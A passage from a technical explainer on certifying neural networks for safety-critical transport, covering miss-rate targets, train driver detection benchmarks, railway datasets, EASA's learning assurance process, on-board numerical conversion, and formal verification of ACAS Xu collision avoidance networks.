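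Wiesbrock's rule for dividing the ODD would help here. If "snow covering the sign" is a separate class, engineers can require the network's miss rate to stay below 12.4% in that class as well as on average. Once the miss rate is about the same throughout each class, treating the remaining misses as independent is also more reasonable. However, this works only for conditions that someone thought to separate.

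### From a minor failure to a catastrophic one

The target in this example is lenient because the pilots are expected to see the signs themselves. If a missed detection could directly cause a catastrophe, the limit would fall from 10⁻³ to 10⁻⁹ per flight hour. With the same budget and number of signs, the system could miss only 2 in 10 billion signs (2 × 10⁻¹⁰).

According to the binomial formula, a miss rate of about 1.6% per image would be enough. The formula is dangerous here because that rate looks achievable, yet the formula leaves out snow, dirt and any other condition that affects all 12 images. The network would also have to miss fewer than 2 signs in 10 billion because of such conditions. If Pai's margins were scaled to the new target, the Hoeffding calculation would require about 4.5 million independent images, and the test would still cover only the average. Counting missed signs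 directly would take far more approaches than anyone could test.

The design would have to change too. Pai's system is a single chain from camera to warning, which he describes as the weakest arrangement, and aviation rules don't allow any single failure to be catastrophic. The system would need a second detection method that doesn't fail in the same conditions, such as comparing the aircraft's position with a map of the airport. The network could then have a less demanding target, provided that the two methods are independent.

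### Using the train driver as the benchmark

Railways may be able to judge a detector against the human driver it would replace. Regulation 402/2013 lets a company compare a new system with one that has proved safe in use. In *Measuring Train Driver Performance as Key to Approval of Driverless Trains*, Tagiew and Balaji (2025) argue that a human driver can be that reference system. The functions and interfaces need only be similar, and Tagiew and Balaji report a consensus that a colour camera is similar enough to the human eye. A detector that relied on other kinds of sensor would need further justification. Comparison with a driver would give learned components on main lines a route to approval other than explicit risk estimation.

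The comparison needs figures for how well drivers detect obstacles, and few exist. Tagiew and Balaji collected earlier measurements, including these:

| Object | Typical distance when the driver detects it | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Person in a safety jacket, by day | 400 m | German field experiments |
| Person without one, by day | 240 m | German field experiments |
| Person or car at night | Under 60 m | German field experiments |
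| Adult-sized target | 323 m | Russian field experiments |
| Child-sized target | 186 m | Russian field experiments |
| Fallen rock | 30 m | Japanese accident records |

The Japanese figure is probably low partly because accident records leave out the rocks that drivers saw in time. Even the better figures are short compared with a train's stopping distance. In the braking example at the start, a train needed 240 metres to stop from 72 km/h, so a driver going any faster who first sees a person at that distance can't stop in time.

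Tagiew and Balaji also published 711 new measurements from two driving simulators. The German Aerospace Center (DLR) tested 25 qualified drivers, and the Technical University of Berlin tested 18. The drivers travelled at 40, 100 or 160 km/h, with different train protection systems or none. Occasionally, a cube appeared about 800 metres ahead, on or beside straight, almost level track. The cubes were 90 or 180 centimetres high, roughly the height of a child or an adult, and were either orange like a safety jacket or a less visible brown. Drivers sounded the horn as soon as they saw one.

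*Evaluating train drivers' performance to inform the development of automatic train operation* (Cogan, Bosch and colleagues, 2025) analysed 690 of the reactions. Average reaction times ranged from 1.1 to 15.7 seconds across conditions. Size had the largest effect, and low contrast made reactions about 25% slower. The table gives results from the DLR simulator, including the distance the train covered before the driver reacted.

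| Cube | At 40 km/h | At 160 km/h |
|---|---|---|
| 180 cm, orange | 2.9 s (32 m) | 1.1 s (51 m) |
| 90 cm, brown | 15.7 s (175 m) | 2.3 s (103 m) |

Drivers took almost seven times as long to notice the small brown cube at the lower speed, but the train had covered less than twice the distance. One likely reason is that an object grows more quickly in the driver's view when the train moves faster. A benchmark based only on reaction time would be misleading because it would make drivers look worst at 40 km/h, when they had the most time left to stop.

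Averages also hide the slow reactions that matter most for safety. *Train Driver Visual Performance* (Cogan and Milius, 2024) used the Berlin data to estimate the chance that a driver travelling at 100 km/h would still not have noticed an orange cube after ten seconds, when the train would have travelled about 280 metres. The chance was about 10% for the large cube and 33% for the small one.

These experiments probably overstate how well drivers perform in service. The drivers knew that cubes would appear, had a clear view and drove for only short periods. More importantly, the published data doesn't include the number of cubes drivers missed altogether, as Tagiew and Balaji acknowledge, and a requirement like the one for No Entry signs needs that number. For now, the data can support a target for how early a detector should see an object, but not for how often it may miss one.

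Accident records offer another way to measure how often drivers avoid collisions. In *Analysing Railway Accidents*, Lahneche, Haag and colleagues (2024) used 611 accidents from one European region. Not every avoided obstacle is recorded, so they assumed that drivers never stop in time at night or on curves, and used the accident rate in those conditions to estimate how often obstacles appear. Straight track by day made up 41.6% of train running but only 33.7% of accidents. From this lower accident rate, they concluded that drivers avoid about 28% of collisions in good visibility, with a range of 16% to 40%, and about 12% overall.

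That would be a very low standard for a driverless train to meet, but the estimate could easily be wrong. If animals or trespassers are more common on the track at night, the method counts collisions that were never likely by day as ones that drivers prevented. If drivers sometimes stop in time on curves, it undercounts the collisions they prevent. The study also classed even very gentle bends as curves. Four of its six contributors work for Futurail, which develops driverless trains and would benefit from a low benchmark. The 12% figure reflects long braking distances as much as poor eyesight, so it is of little use for deciding how well a camera should see.

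### Seeing an object and judging the risk

A system could match train drivers at spotting objects and still be much worse at driving. Müller and Schmidt (2024) point out in *Beyond object identification* that a train entering a station passes many people close to the track, nearly all of whom are waiting. If the train braked for every person it detected, it could hardly run. It has to work out which people might step onto the track, often early, because it takes so long to stop.

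Müller and Schmidt showed 33 train drivers 15 photographs and asked how dangerous each scene was, why, and what would make it more or less so. The answers contained 11,741 statements about risk. Drivers talked about where people were and how they were moving, but also about whether those people had noticed the train and what they seemed to intend. For example, drivers may worry less about a track worker near the rails than about a child at the same distance, because they expect the worker to know when to move.

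The interviews show what drivers say they consider, but not whether their predictions are correct. A driver who worries about someone in a hood at the end of a platform may usually be wrong. The objection still identifies a gap in the simulator data, because drivers in the experiments were told to react to every cube without judging whether it was dangerous. A network that matched their reaction times would therefore reproduce only part of the driver's job.

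One response is to set separate requirements for each part. *Mainline Automatic Train Horn and Brake Performance Metric* (Tagiew, 2023) proposes dividing a train's perception into smaller functions and measuring each one. There could then be one target for detecting a person and another for predicting whether that person will enter the track. A simpler design would brake only for people already in the train's path, and conventional software could make that decision from the detector's output. This design would not have to predict what people will do, but it would react too late to some people whom an attentive driver would have warned with the horn.

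In July 2025 the German standards body DIN (2025) published a specification for measuring driver performance. The specification covers several measures, including reaction time, distance to the obstacle and the share of accidents avoided, but it doesn't set the values that a driverless train must reach for approval. A developer who chooses the human benchmark therefore has to agree with the authorities on which measure to use and what value the train must reach.

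## Collecting data, training the network and installing it on board

Once engineers have a requirement for a detector, they have to gather images, train a network that meets the requirement and install it on a computer in the vehicle. A mistake at any of these stages can make the network worse without causing an obvious fault. Learning assurance is the planned work of preventing such mistakes and collecting evidence that the network meets its requirements. EASA describes the steps in the second issue of its concept paper on machine learning, from March 2024. *Artificial intelligence trustworthiness*, the terms of reference for EASA's new rules, names that issue as the basis for the rules. European railway standards have no equivalent, but the same steps would suit a network that detects people on the track.

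Engineers often draw conventional development as a V, with requirements and design going down the left side and testing going up the right. EASA's process has two Vs side by side, which make a W. In the first V, developers collect data, train a network and verify it on their own computers. In the second, they convert it into software for the on-board computer and verify it again. They may return to earlier steps many times, because poor results often mean the data has to change.

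### Data requirements

Developers use the operational design domain (ODD) to work out what the data must contain. For a train's camera, this includes weather, light and image properties such as contrast and blur from vibration. EASA asks for written requirements on the data's source, accuracy, labelling and protection from corruption. Experts then review the list of conditions and their ranges.

The data must also be complete, meaning that every relevant condition appears in it, and representative, meaning that the conditions appear about as often as they do in service. These requirements can conflict. If someone is on the track in one image out of 100,000, a representative set of 2,500 images will probably contain no such image. Developers can add staged scenes, but must then correct for them when estimating a failure rate.

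One way to check completeness is to divide the ODD into boxes, one for each combination of conditions, and count the images in each. With ten properties of five classes each, as in the earlier example, there are almost 10 million boxes, so 2,500 images would leave at least 99.97% of them empty. EASA's later check on the trained network is more achievable because it covers only pairs of conditions. Ten properties make 45 pairs, each with 25 combinations, for a total of 1,125. The check would cover rain in the dark, but not necessarily rain in the dark on a curve.

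These counts work only for conditions that someone has listed. EASA accepts that nobody can list every possible background in an image, and that comparing simple properties such as brightness may not be thorough enough. Developers can also reduce each image to a point on a two-dimensional plot and look for empty areas or dense clusters. An empty area may indicate missing data, but the data may still be incomplete even if the points are evenly spread.

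### Why images from cars transfer poorly

Car developers already have large public collections of labelled images, but the main obstacle to reusing them for trains is that trains need to detect people from farther away. In the earlier braking example, a train at 72 km/h needed 240 metres to stop. A car that brakes at 7 m/s² after a one-second delay needs about 49 metres from the same speed. In a camera image 1,080 pixels high that covers 30° vertically, a person 1.8 metres tall is about 75 pixels high at 49 metres, but only about 15 at 240 metres. Training mostly on nearby pedestrians gives a network few examples of people that small.

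Trains can't steer round an obstacle, and they routinely pass close to people on platforms. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) argue in *RailVQA* that tests designed for road scenes therefore don't transfer directly to trains. They add that rare events often cause serious railway accidents. Ordinary recordings from a driver's cab are least likely to include these events.

### Railway images and their labels

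Railway collections exist, but Bätz and colleagues found that each had gaps. The table shows some of the larger or more relevant ones.

| Dataset | Size | Content | Limitation for obstacle detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| RailSem19 | 8,500 images | Driver's view, from 530 videos | Few objects labelled in each image |
| FRSign | 105,352 images | French signals | Many nearly identical images |
| RailGoerl24 | 12,205 images | Staged danger with people and bicycles | All from one location |
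| OSDaR23 | 1,534 moments in 45 sequences | Cameras, infrared, radar and laser scanning | No rural scenes |

OSDaR26 extends OSDaR23 to 15,646 moments and adds rural scenes. For the RAIL-BENCH benchmark, Bätz and colleagues combined images from both datasets with unpublished recordings and YouTube videos. They chose the images by hand for maximum variety. This makes the set more complete but less representative, so the share of people a detector misses in it is not an estimate of the share it would miss in service.

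Labels can also be wrong. RAWPED is a set of 22,302 railway images with people marked. Bätz and colleagues left it out of their comparison because its labels are incomplete in all 135 scenes. When a network finds an unlabelled person during training, the detection counts as an error, so the network may learn to ignore similar people.

AI can now do some of the labelling. Zhang and colleagues used a large vision-language model to write 20,000 questions and answers about railway images. They checked a sample of 1,000, and over 95% passed. That may be good enough for comparing models. But if a few labels in every hundred were wrong, engineers couldn't confirm a miss rate of one in 10,000 without checking every apparent error by hand.

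A labelling rule can do as much harm as careless labelling. In the railway dataset RailSem19, plants growing between the rails usually count as track, not vegetation. Bätz and colleagues tested DeepLabV3+, a network that marks vegetation in images. They first trained it on Cityscapes, a driving dataset of street scenes, and then trained two copies further on different railway images. A score of 100 means the marked area matches the human label exactly.

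| Training data | Score over the whole image | Score between the rails |
|---|---|---|
| Street scenes only | 81.3 | 20.0 |
| Street scenes, then RailSem19 | 84.7 | 16.7 |
| Street scenes, then RAIL-BENCH | 90.0 | 60.3 |

The railway images with the unsuitable labelling rule improved the overall score but made the network slightly worse between the rails, where vegetation matters more for safety. For low plants alone, the RailSem19 version scored 41.4 overall but 0.1 between the rails, a drop that developers would have missed if they had measured only the overall score. Only 65 test images had the labels needed to score the area between the rails, but a drop that large is unlikely to be due to chance.

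### Keeping the test data separate

EASA asks developers to split the data into three sets. Developers use the training set to adjust the network's weights, the validation set to compare versions, and the test set to measure the version they choose. For safety-related uses, the test set must share no data with the other two, and ideally it should come from the real world.

A train at 72 km/h with a camera taking ten pictures a second moves only two metres between pictures. If developers assign these pictures to the training and test sets at random, the test set will be full of near-copies of training images, even if they remove exact duplicates. The network can then score well by memorising the scene, and developers may notice the mistake only when the score drops on a new line. RAIL-BENCH avoids this by splitting the pictures by place.

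The sets can also become mixed over time. If developers change the network in response to a poor test result, the test set has influenced the design, and EASA warns that they may need a new one. Bätz and colleagues keep the RAIL-BENCH test labels secret and score submissions automatically, but a team could still tune its network through repeated submissions. Some RAIL-BENCH images come from public datasets, so a team that trains on those datasets should check that it hasn't included any of the test images.

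### Training and the limits of a guarantee

Before training, developers record the network's structure, the training algorithm, the starting values and the performance they expect. Afterwards they keep the training curves, which show how the error changed. If the error keeps falling on the training images but rises on the validation images, the network is memorising its examples. EASA also wants to know how much the result changes if developers replace some images, introduce a few wrong labels or start from different random weights. A large change suggests that a good result was partly luck. The finished network must not keep learning in service.

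Developers must also give a generalisation bound, which limits how far the error in service could exceed the error they measured. One approach uses the size of the training set, N, and the network's VC dimension, d, which measures how complicated a pattern the network could fit. With probability 1 − δ, the gap between the two error rates is below

√[(d · ln(2N/d) + ln(1/δ)) / N].

Suppose d is one million, which is modest for a modern network, and there are also one million training images. The gap is then about √(ln 2), or 0.83, so a network with a 1% error in training could have an error of up to 84% in service. That bound is useless as a guarantee. Reducing the gap to one percentage point would take about 124 billion images.

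EASA acknowledges that such bounds are often too loose for neural networks unless developers have an unreasonable amount of data. It suggests getting the bound from a large, separate test set instead, because that calculation doesn't depend on the network's complexity. Pai's figure of 26,393 images for the No Entry signs came from this kind of calculation.

### What a benchmark score shows

Developers verify the trained network by measuring its performance on the test set, and pass the result to the engineers who assess safety. EASA also asks for tests with sensor noise, snow and fog, with images from outside the ODD, and with adversarial inputs chosen to make the network fail.

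RAIL-BENCH gives an idea of how well detectors perform on varied railway scenes. Bätz and colleagues tested two detectors trained on COCO, a general collection of photographs, before and after further training on RAIL-BENCH images.

| Object | DINO-DETR before | DINO-DETR after | YOLO11L before | YOLO11L after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person | 54.5 | 71.2 | 45.4 | 58.7 |
| Road vehicle | 31.5 | 45.5 | 26.9 | 32.0 |
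| Signal | 14.9 | 35.1 | 9.1 | 26.7 |
| Bicycle | 11.2 | 15.3 | 6.9 | 4.4 |

The scores are average precision, on a scale from 0 to 100. A box counts as correct if the area it shares with the human-drawn box is at least half of the total area the two boxes cover. As developers lower the confidence the detector needs to report a person, it finds more people but raises more false alarms. Average precision combines the results across all these confidence settings, so a score of 71.2 doesn't mean the detector finds 71.2% of people. A train would use one setting, and its engineers would need the miss rate and false alarm rate at that setting.

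The comparison is good evidence that training on railway images improves detection, even of people, whom the detectors had already learned to recognise from other data. Retraining can also make detection worse, as it did for YOLO11L with bicycles.

The scores are much weaker evidence about safety. Someone standing safely on a platform counts as much as someone on the track, and each image counts separately, whereas a train gets many chances to see the same person. These differences can make a detector look better or worse than it would be in service. A box that is slightly too large may count as an error even though the train would have braked correctly. The test set is also small, at 500 images. A high score is a good reason to test a detector further, but it can't replace measuring how often the detector misses a person on the track over the train's whole approach.

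### How a network can change when it is installed

Developers usually train a network on powerful computers and then convert it to run on a smaller computer on board. They remove the parts needed only for training, and may store the weights with fewer digits to save memory and time. A compiler then turns the result into instructions for the processor. Each of these steps can change the network's output.

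Even the order in which a computer adds numbers can change the total, because it rounds intermediate results. Suppose a computer keeps three significant digits and has to add 1,000, 4 and 4. If it adds the 4s to 1,000 one at a time, it rounds 1,004 to 1,000 each time and ends with 1,000. If it adds the two 4s first, it gets 1,008, which it rounds to 1,010. Real computers keep many more digits, but a neural network may do millions of such additions. If a detector reports a person only when its confidence is at least 0.500, a small difference that lowers the confidence from 0.503 to 0.497 makes it miss the person.

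In *Implementation of airborne ML models with semantics preservation*, Valot, Fabre and colleagues (2025) propose a way to control how much a trained network's output changes when it is converted to run on board. They work out how much the output may change before the network could break one of its requirements. For example, suppose the error must never exceed 1.0 and the trained network's largest error is 0.55. If conversion changes the output by at most 0.44, the installed network's error can't exceed 0.99 on the same inputs. Developers could instead try to reproduce every calculation exactly, but this can be expensive.

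They tried this on a network that estimates a helicopter's weight, using 4,288 test samples. The strictest requirement, on how much of the variation in weight the network explained, allowed the output to change by no more than 0.008.

| Number format | Largest change in output | Within the limit? |
|---|---|---|
| 32-bit floating point, on an avionics processor | 0.0000007 | Yes |
| 16-bit integer | 0.0004 | Yes |
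| 14-bit integer | 0.002 | Yes |
| 16-bit floating point | 0.003 | Yes |
| bfloat16 | 0.02 | No |
| 12-bit integer | 0.02 | No |
| 10-bit integer | 0.03 | No |

16-bit floating point and bfloat16 both use 16 bits, but bfloat16 is less precise, and only bfloat16 failed, so choosing "a 16-bit format" is not specific enough. The results cover only the test samples, and another input could still produce a larger change. Valot and colleagues also explain how to apply the method to object detectors, by moving the corners of each box as far as the margin allows and recalculating the score. Their experiments, however, were on networks that estimate a number.

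### Verification on the target hardware

EASA asks developers to rerun the test set on the converted network and explain any difference from the earlier results. They must then test the network on the on-board computer and with the real sensors. A new camera can introduce errors even if the conversion was perfect, because its images may differ from those used in training.

The helicopter project later reached this stage. Valot, Mechouche and colleagues (2026) explain in *Towards On-Board Implementation of ML-Based Helicopter Weight Estimator* that helicopters have no on-board weight sensor, so crews rely on a cautious estimate. The network calculates the weight at take-off from 14 flight measurements, such as speed and engine power, at 25 points in time. Its average error on 2,110 test samples was 1.9% of the maximum take-off weight, below the 3% limit.

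In tests by Valot and colleagues, the installed network had to give exactly the same outputs as the trained one. They tried nine combinations of processor, compiler and number format, and eight matched on every test sample. The ninth differed because the compiler had used an instruction that multiplies and adds in one step, rounding once instead of twice. A stricter compiler setting fixed the problem. Nobody had changed the network or its weights, so a review of the training records would not have found the difference.

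An obstacle detector would be harder to install, because image networks usually need much more computing power. Developers may need an accelerator, a chip specialised for neural-network arithmetic, and EASA says that graphics processors will need separate guidance. Faure-Gignoux, Delmas and colleagues (2025), in *Open-source Stand-Alone Versatile Tensor Accelerator*, found that a standard machine-learning compiler made so many transformations that engineers would struggle to trace them. They wrote a simpler compiler that saves the result of each step for inspection, and demonstrated it in simulation on LeNet-5, a very small image network. Their accelerator stores the network's weights as 8-bit integers. Image networks may tolerate this better than the weight estimator would, but developers would have to measure the effect. If the 8-bit format changes the network's behaviour, EASA expects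 them to verify the trained network again.

### From Issue 02 to Proposed Issue 03

Issue 02 covers AI that assists people or works under their supervision. It leaves out level 3 of EASA's scale, which would include a detector that stopped a train with nobody on board. EASA published Proposed Issue 03 on 3 June 2026 to cover that level, and took comments until 12 August. The draft also adds reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error, and symbolic AI, which reasons from an explicit store of knowledge (EASA, 2026).

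The blog post *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026) describes how the W-shaped process changes to fit the new techniques. The first V now covers the scenarios in which a system practises and the knowledge it reasons from, as well as data. The draft also covers large language models. For an obstacle detector trained on labelled images, the extension to level 3 probably matters more than the new techniques.

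### Does careful data handling limit errors?

The main criticism of learning assurance is that good records don't limit the network's errors. A developer could document the origin of every image, label each one correctly and keep the three sets apart, and still produce a network that misses one person in a hundred. The objective that comes closest to setting a limit is the generalisation bound, but the usual bounds for neural networks are too loose to help. EASA acknowledges that judging whether the data is complete still takes extensive expert work. Aviation Today (2021) had already quoted EASA as calling performance on unseen data the main challenge.

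The best justification for the records is that they make the test result believable. Pai's calculation limits the average error only if the test images are independent and representative, and nobody can judge that without knowing where they came from. According to *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm*, EASA's draft aims for "bounded and managed uncertainty" rather than complete proof, with the operational design domain (ODD) setting the boundary. Valot and colleagues note that the current guidance applies only to components whose failure would be minor or major, so it doesn't yet rely on this evidence to prevent a catastrophe.

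The reply works for modest targets but not for strict ones. As in the No Entry sign example, a rare condition such as snow hardly affects whether the network meets a limit of about 10% per image, but it can make the network exceed a limit of 2 missed signs in 10,000. If the test images leave out that condition, adding more images of the same kind won't reveal the problem.

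## Proving properties of neural networks

Formal proof, which engineers already use on conventional software, can also rule out some mistakes in a neural network that test images would miss. Engineers choose a region of inputs, such as all encounters with another aircraft straight ahead and closing, and an output that the network must never give there, such as "clear of conflict". A program called a verifier then searches the region for a counterexample, which is an input that produces the forbidden output. It may find one, prove that none exists, or run out of time. The B method proves each design step of a conventional program, whereas a verifier can check only the finished network.

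### A network small enough to check by hand

Most verifiers work best on networks built from rectified linear units (ReLUs). A ReLU leaves a positive number unchanged and turns a negative one into zero, so ReLU(z) = max(0, z). Take a network with one input x, two ReLUs and one output y:

a = ReLU(x), b = ReLU(−x), y = a + b.

Suppose x can be anything from −1 to 1, and y must never exceed 1.5. The method that requires the least computation tracks the lowest and highest possible value at each step. Here a and b each lie between 0 and 1, so y must lie between 0 and 2. That range includes forbidden values, but it doesn't show that the network can produce them. The bounds are too loose to settle the question because they don't reflect the fact that a and b can never both be positive.

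The verifier can get tighter bounds by splitting the problem according to whether x is positive or negative.

| Case | a | b | y |
|---|---|---|---|
| x from 0 to 1 | 0 to 1 | 0 | 0 to 1 |
| x from −1 to 0 | 0 | 0 to 1 | 0 to 1 |

In both cases y is at most 1, which completes the proof. If the limit had been 0.9, these bounds would still not have proved or disproved the property, but testing x = 1 would have given a counterexample.

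Splitting can take a lot of computation because each ReLU can double the number of cases. A network with 20 ReLUs has up to about a million cases, and one with 300 has up to 2³⁰⁰, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰. Katz, Barrett and colleagues proved in *Reluplex* (2017) that the general problem is NP-complete, so no known method is fast on every network of this kind. In practice a verifier rarely needs all the cases, because a few splits often tighten the bounds enough to settle the remaining ReLUs.

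Better bounds also reduce the splitting. When x is between −1 and 1, ReLU(x) never rises above the straight line (x + 1)/2, and ReLU(−x) never rises above (1 − x)/2. Adding the two lines gives

y ≤ (x + 1)/2 + (1 − x)/2 = 1.

The x cancels, so this proves the property without splitting cases. The lines work better than the intervals because they preserve the shared dependence of a and b on the same input. The best current verifiers use such bounds and split cases only when the bounds are too loose.

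### Why collision avoidance tables outgrew the aircraft

Researchers developed many of these methods on the collision avoidance system ACAS X. Its designers described an encounter between two aircraft as a Markov decision process. In this model, each advisory changes the probabilities of where the aircraft will be next, and the model penalises collisions and unnecessary alerts. The score of advisory a in situation s is

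Q(s, a) = R(s, a) + Σ P(s′ | s, a) · max Q(s′, a′),

where R is the reward or penalty for the current step, P is the probability of reaching situation s′ next, and the maximum is over the advisories a′ available there. A computer on the ground calculates all the scores in advance. In flight, the system looks up the current situation and issues the advisory with the best score.

The version for unmanned aircraft, ACAS Xu, can advise a weak or strong turn to either side, or report "clear of conflict". It uses seven quantities: the distance to the other aircraft, its bearing and heading, both speeds, the time until the aircraft lose vertical separation, and the previous advisory. A table with seven dimensions quickly becomes very large, and Julian, Kochenderfer and Owen (2018) report in *Deep Neural Network Compression for Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* that the original scores took up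 hundreds of gigabytes. Removing points where the scores changed smoothly made the table 180 times smaller, but its 120 million remaining grid points, with five scores each, still needed over 2 GB. Older avionics could hold about 120 MB, and certifying new aircraft computers is slow and expensive.

Julian and his colleagues trained a 2.4 MB network to reproduce the table's scores. With the usual training method, the network kept only 72–74% of the table's turn advisories, because a small error can change which of two close scores is best. Penalising errors more heavily when they lowered the best advisory's score or raised another's increased the figure to 90–94%. In simulated encounters, the network did better than the table on most measures, probably because it smoothed out the steps between grid points. But a good average in simulation doesn't show what happens when the network and the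 table disagree.

### Reluplex and its ten properties

Reluplex was the first practical attempt to prove properties of neural networks. Earlier verifiers could handle networks with 10 to 20 hidden units, but by 2017 the ACAS Xu prototype consisted of 45 networks with 300 hidden units (ReLUs) each. It had one network for each combination of previous advisory and time to loss of vertical separation.

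Reluplex extends the simplex method, a standard way of solving sets of linear constraints. It temporarily allows values that violate some ReLU constraints, then repairs the violations one at a time, and splits a ReLU into two cases only if repeated repairs fail. After it had split about a tenth of the ReLUs, the tighter bounds often determined which case applied to each of the others. On eight simple test problems, the best general-purpose solver finished three within four hours, while Reluplex finished all eight in under two minutes each.

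Katz and colleagues then checked ten properties that matter for flying. The table shows six of them.

| Property | Networks | Result | Total time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distant, much slower intruder: the "clear of conflict" score stays within a limit | 45 | 41 proved, 4 timed out | 110 hours |
| Similar encounter: "clear of conflict" is never the worst-scored advisory | 36 | 1 proved, 35 counterexamples | 23 hours |
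| Intruder straight ahead and approaching: never "clear of conflict" | 42 | All proved | 8 hours |
| Intruder close, coming from the left: "strong right" | 1 | Proved | 5 hours |
| Large vertical separation: never a strong turn | 1 | Timed out | – |
| Large vertical separation after "weak left": "weak left" or "clear of conflict" | 1 | Counterexample | 11 hours |

The counterexample to the last property was a real mistake, an input on which the network disagreed with the table, and the developers planned to retrain the network. The 35 counterexamples to the second property were harmless. The networks tend to repeat their previous advisory, so they may rank "clear of conflict" last even when the other aircraft is far away. The researchers decided this was acceptable, so the property was too strict.

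### What verifiers can do in 2026

The ACAS Xu problems are now easy for current verifiers. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports that three verifiers solved all 186 of them, with a limit of 116 seconds for each. They found 139 proofs and 47 counterexamples, and settled the cases on which Reluplex had timed out. Newer hardware accounts for some of the improvement, but better bounds matter too, because the number of cases doubles with every ReLU and faster computers alone can't keep up.

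The winner, α,β-CROWN, solved 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main competition, or 94%. The largest network had 138 million parameters, compared with about 13,000 in an ACAS Xu network. The runner-up, Vibecheck, solved 3,108. Its two developers had an AI tool, Claude Code, write it in two months, so building a good verifier no longer takes years of programming. The 94% doesn't predict success on a new network, because the competitors vote on which problems to include, and many of them cover only a tiny region around one input.

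One set of problems comes from Collins Aerospace, whose networks estimate how long an aircraft part will last. Nobody has a table of correct answers, but engineers can state some requirements, such as that the estimate should move in the expected direction when a measurement gets worse. Seven verifiers solved all 62 problems, proving that the requirement held in 45 and finding counterexamples in 17.

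Verifiers can be wrong. Eight of the 13 in the competition gave at least one incorrect answer or reported a counterexample without supplying a valid one. α,β-CROWN did so once and the fourth-placed NeuralSAT 94 times, while Vibecheck had no recorded errors. The true number of errors could be higher, because the organisers usually notice a false proof only when another verifier finds a counterexample. They want every verifier to eventually write out its proofs so that a separate program can check them. Developers would then need to qualify only the checking program, as with proofs written by AI.

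A yes-or-no answer also doesn't show whether a network meets a failure-rate target, since a network with one tiny faulty region fails verification even if no aircraft will ever enter that region. *Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks via Efficient Probabilistic Hull Generation* (2026) instead calculates upper and lower bounds on the probability that an ACAS Xu network breaks a property. The method set aside regions smaller than 10⁻⁵ in its tests, so it is far from supporting a limit of 10⁻⁹ per flight hour.

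### From one advisory to a whole encounter

Each Reluplex property describes a single output of the network. An aircraft could turn every time another aircraft was straight ahead, as the third property requires, and still collide because it turned left one second and right the next. To rule that out, a proof has to include how the aircraft move and how each advisory affects the next advisory. Engineers call this closed-loop verification.

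Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, worked backwards from collisions. They counted two aircraft as colliding if they were within 500 feet horizontally with no vertical separation, and divided all such situations into small cells. For each cell, they calculated where the aircraft must have been one second earlier, and kept only the positions from which the network would have issued the advisory that led to the collision. They repeated this second by second. If they could trace a collision back to a distance of more than 60,760 feet (18.5 km), where the system is not yet active, an ordinary encounter could end in a collision.

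To make this manageable, they rounded the positions, speeds and headings before giving them to the network. They could then run the network on each rounded input instead of analysing its ReLUs. They also made very favourable assumptions: the sensors were perfect, the aircraft obeyed every advisory immediately, and the other aircraft flew straight at a constant speed.

The networks still allowed collisions. Bak and Tran used finer and finer rounding until they found collisions that also happened without any rounding, so rounding was not the cause. They could prove the rounded system safe with tighter limits on the aircraft's own speed. The networks were early prototypes, so the result is of little use for judging the ACAS X tables, but it is strong evidence that a network can pass sensible single-answer checks and still be unsafe. According to Christensen and colleagues, earlier researchers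 also completed closed-loop proofs of collision avoidance properties for networks in two simplified systems based on ACAS X.

In a newer approach, engineers train a second network, called a safety certificate, to label situations as safe, so the verifier does not have to follow an encounter step by step. The verifier must prove that no labelled situation breaks a safety limit and that the controller can never move from a labelled situation to an unlabelled one. If both hold, a system that starts in a labelled situation stays safe indefinitely. The 2026 competition included 12 problems of this kind, and three verifiers solved them all, with six proofs and six counterexamples. The control tasks were small, with two to six variables, and the proofs apply to a real vehicle only if the model of its movement is accurate.

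### Safety Nets: storing the network's mistakes

The German Aerospace Center (DLR) avoids most of this analysis with what it calls a Safety Net. Christensen and colleagues train a network on a collision avoidance table, run it on every grid point, and store the correct advisory wherever the network is wrong. In flight, the system rounds the current situation to the nearest grid point and uses the stored advisory for that point if there is one. Otherwise, it uses the network's advisory.

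They built Safety Nets for the same two simplified systems, one that advises turns and one that advises climbs and descents.

| | Horizontal | Vertical |
|---|---|---|
| Grid points | 2.15 million | 36.5 million |
| Share the network gets right | 99.65% | 97.77% |
| Size of the networks | 3.22 MiB | 1.44 MiB |
| Size of the stored mistakes | 1.54 MiB | 221.40 MiB |
| Total size | 4.76 MiB | 222.83 MiB |
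| Time per advisory on a desktop processor | 20 microseconds | 46 microseconds |

Both would fit on a current flight management computer with 512 MB of memory, and they are easily fast enough, since ACAS X updates its advisory only about once a second.

The DLR team claims that the combined system makes no errors, which is true by construction at the grid points. The networks get about 7,500 horizontal and 810,000 vertical points wrong, but the store contains all of them. A worse network would need a bigger store, but the system would be just as accurate. The team trained and tested the networks on the same data. This is reasonable here because the data is the complete specification and the networks only have to memorise it, though it would be a serious mistake for an obstacle detector. The loose generalisation bounds described earlier are not a problem across the grid, because it contains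 no unseen cases.

Real aircraft are almost never exactly on a grid point. The horizontal system has 41 values for the other aircraft's bearing, or one every 9° if they are evenly spaced. At a distance of 10,000 feet, rounding by half a step moves the other aircraft sideways by almost 800 feet, which is more than the 500 feet within which Bak and Tran count a collision. The guarantee doesn't show that the rounded advisory is safe. *A Safety Net* (2021) proved agreement over whole boxes between the grid points, but only at fixed speeds and with no time left before the aircraft lost vertical separation.

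The simplified model is also much smaller than ACAS X. The horizontal version fixes both aircraft at 200 feet per second (118 knots), while the standard covers speeds up to 600 knots. Christensen and colleagues estimate that the full ACAS Xu would need about 1.2 billion grid points per network, compared with 53,792 in their horizontal system, and warn that a production version would be considerably larger.

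The network may not save any memory in this example. The team compares its totals with the 4 GiB or more that a full ACAS X table needs, but that table covers far more situations and stores a score for every advisory, whereas the Safety Net returns only the best one. A plain list with one byte for each grid point would hold the same information as the Safety Net in about 2 MiB for the horizontal system and 35 MiB for the vertical one, less than the corresponding Safety Net in each case. More compact storage could reduce the vertical Safety Net to an estimated 20 MiB, so the method may still be useful for larger tables, though these results don't show this.

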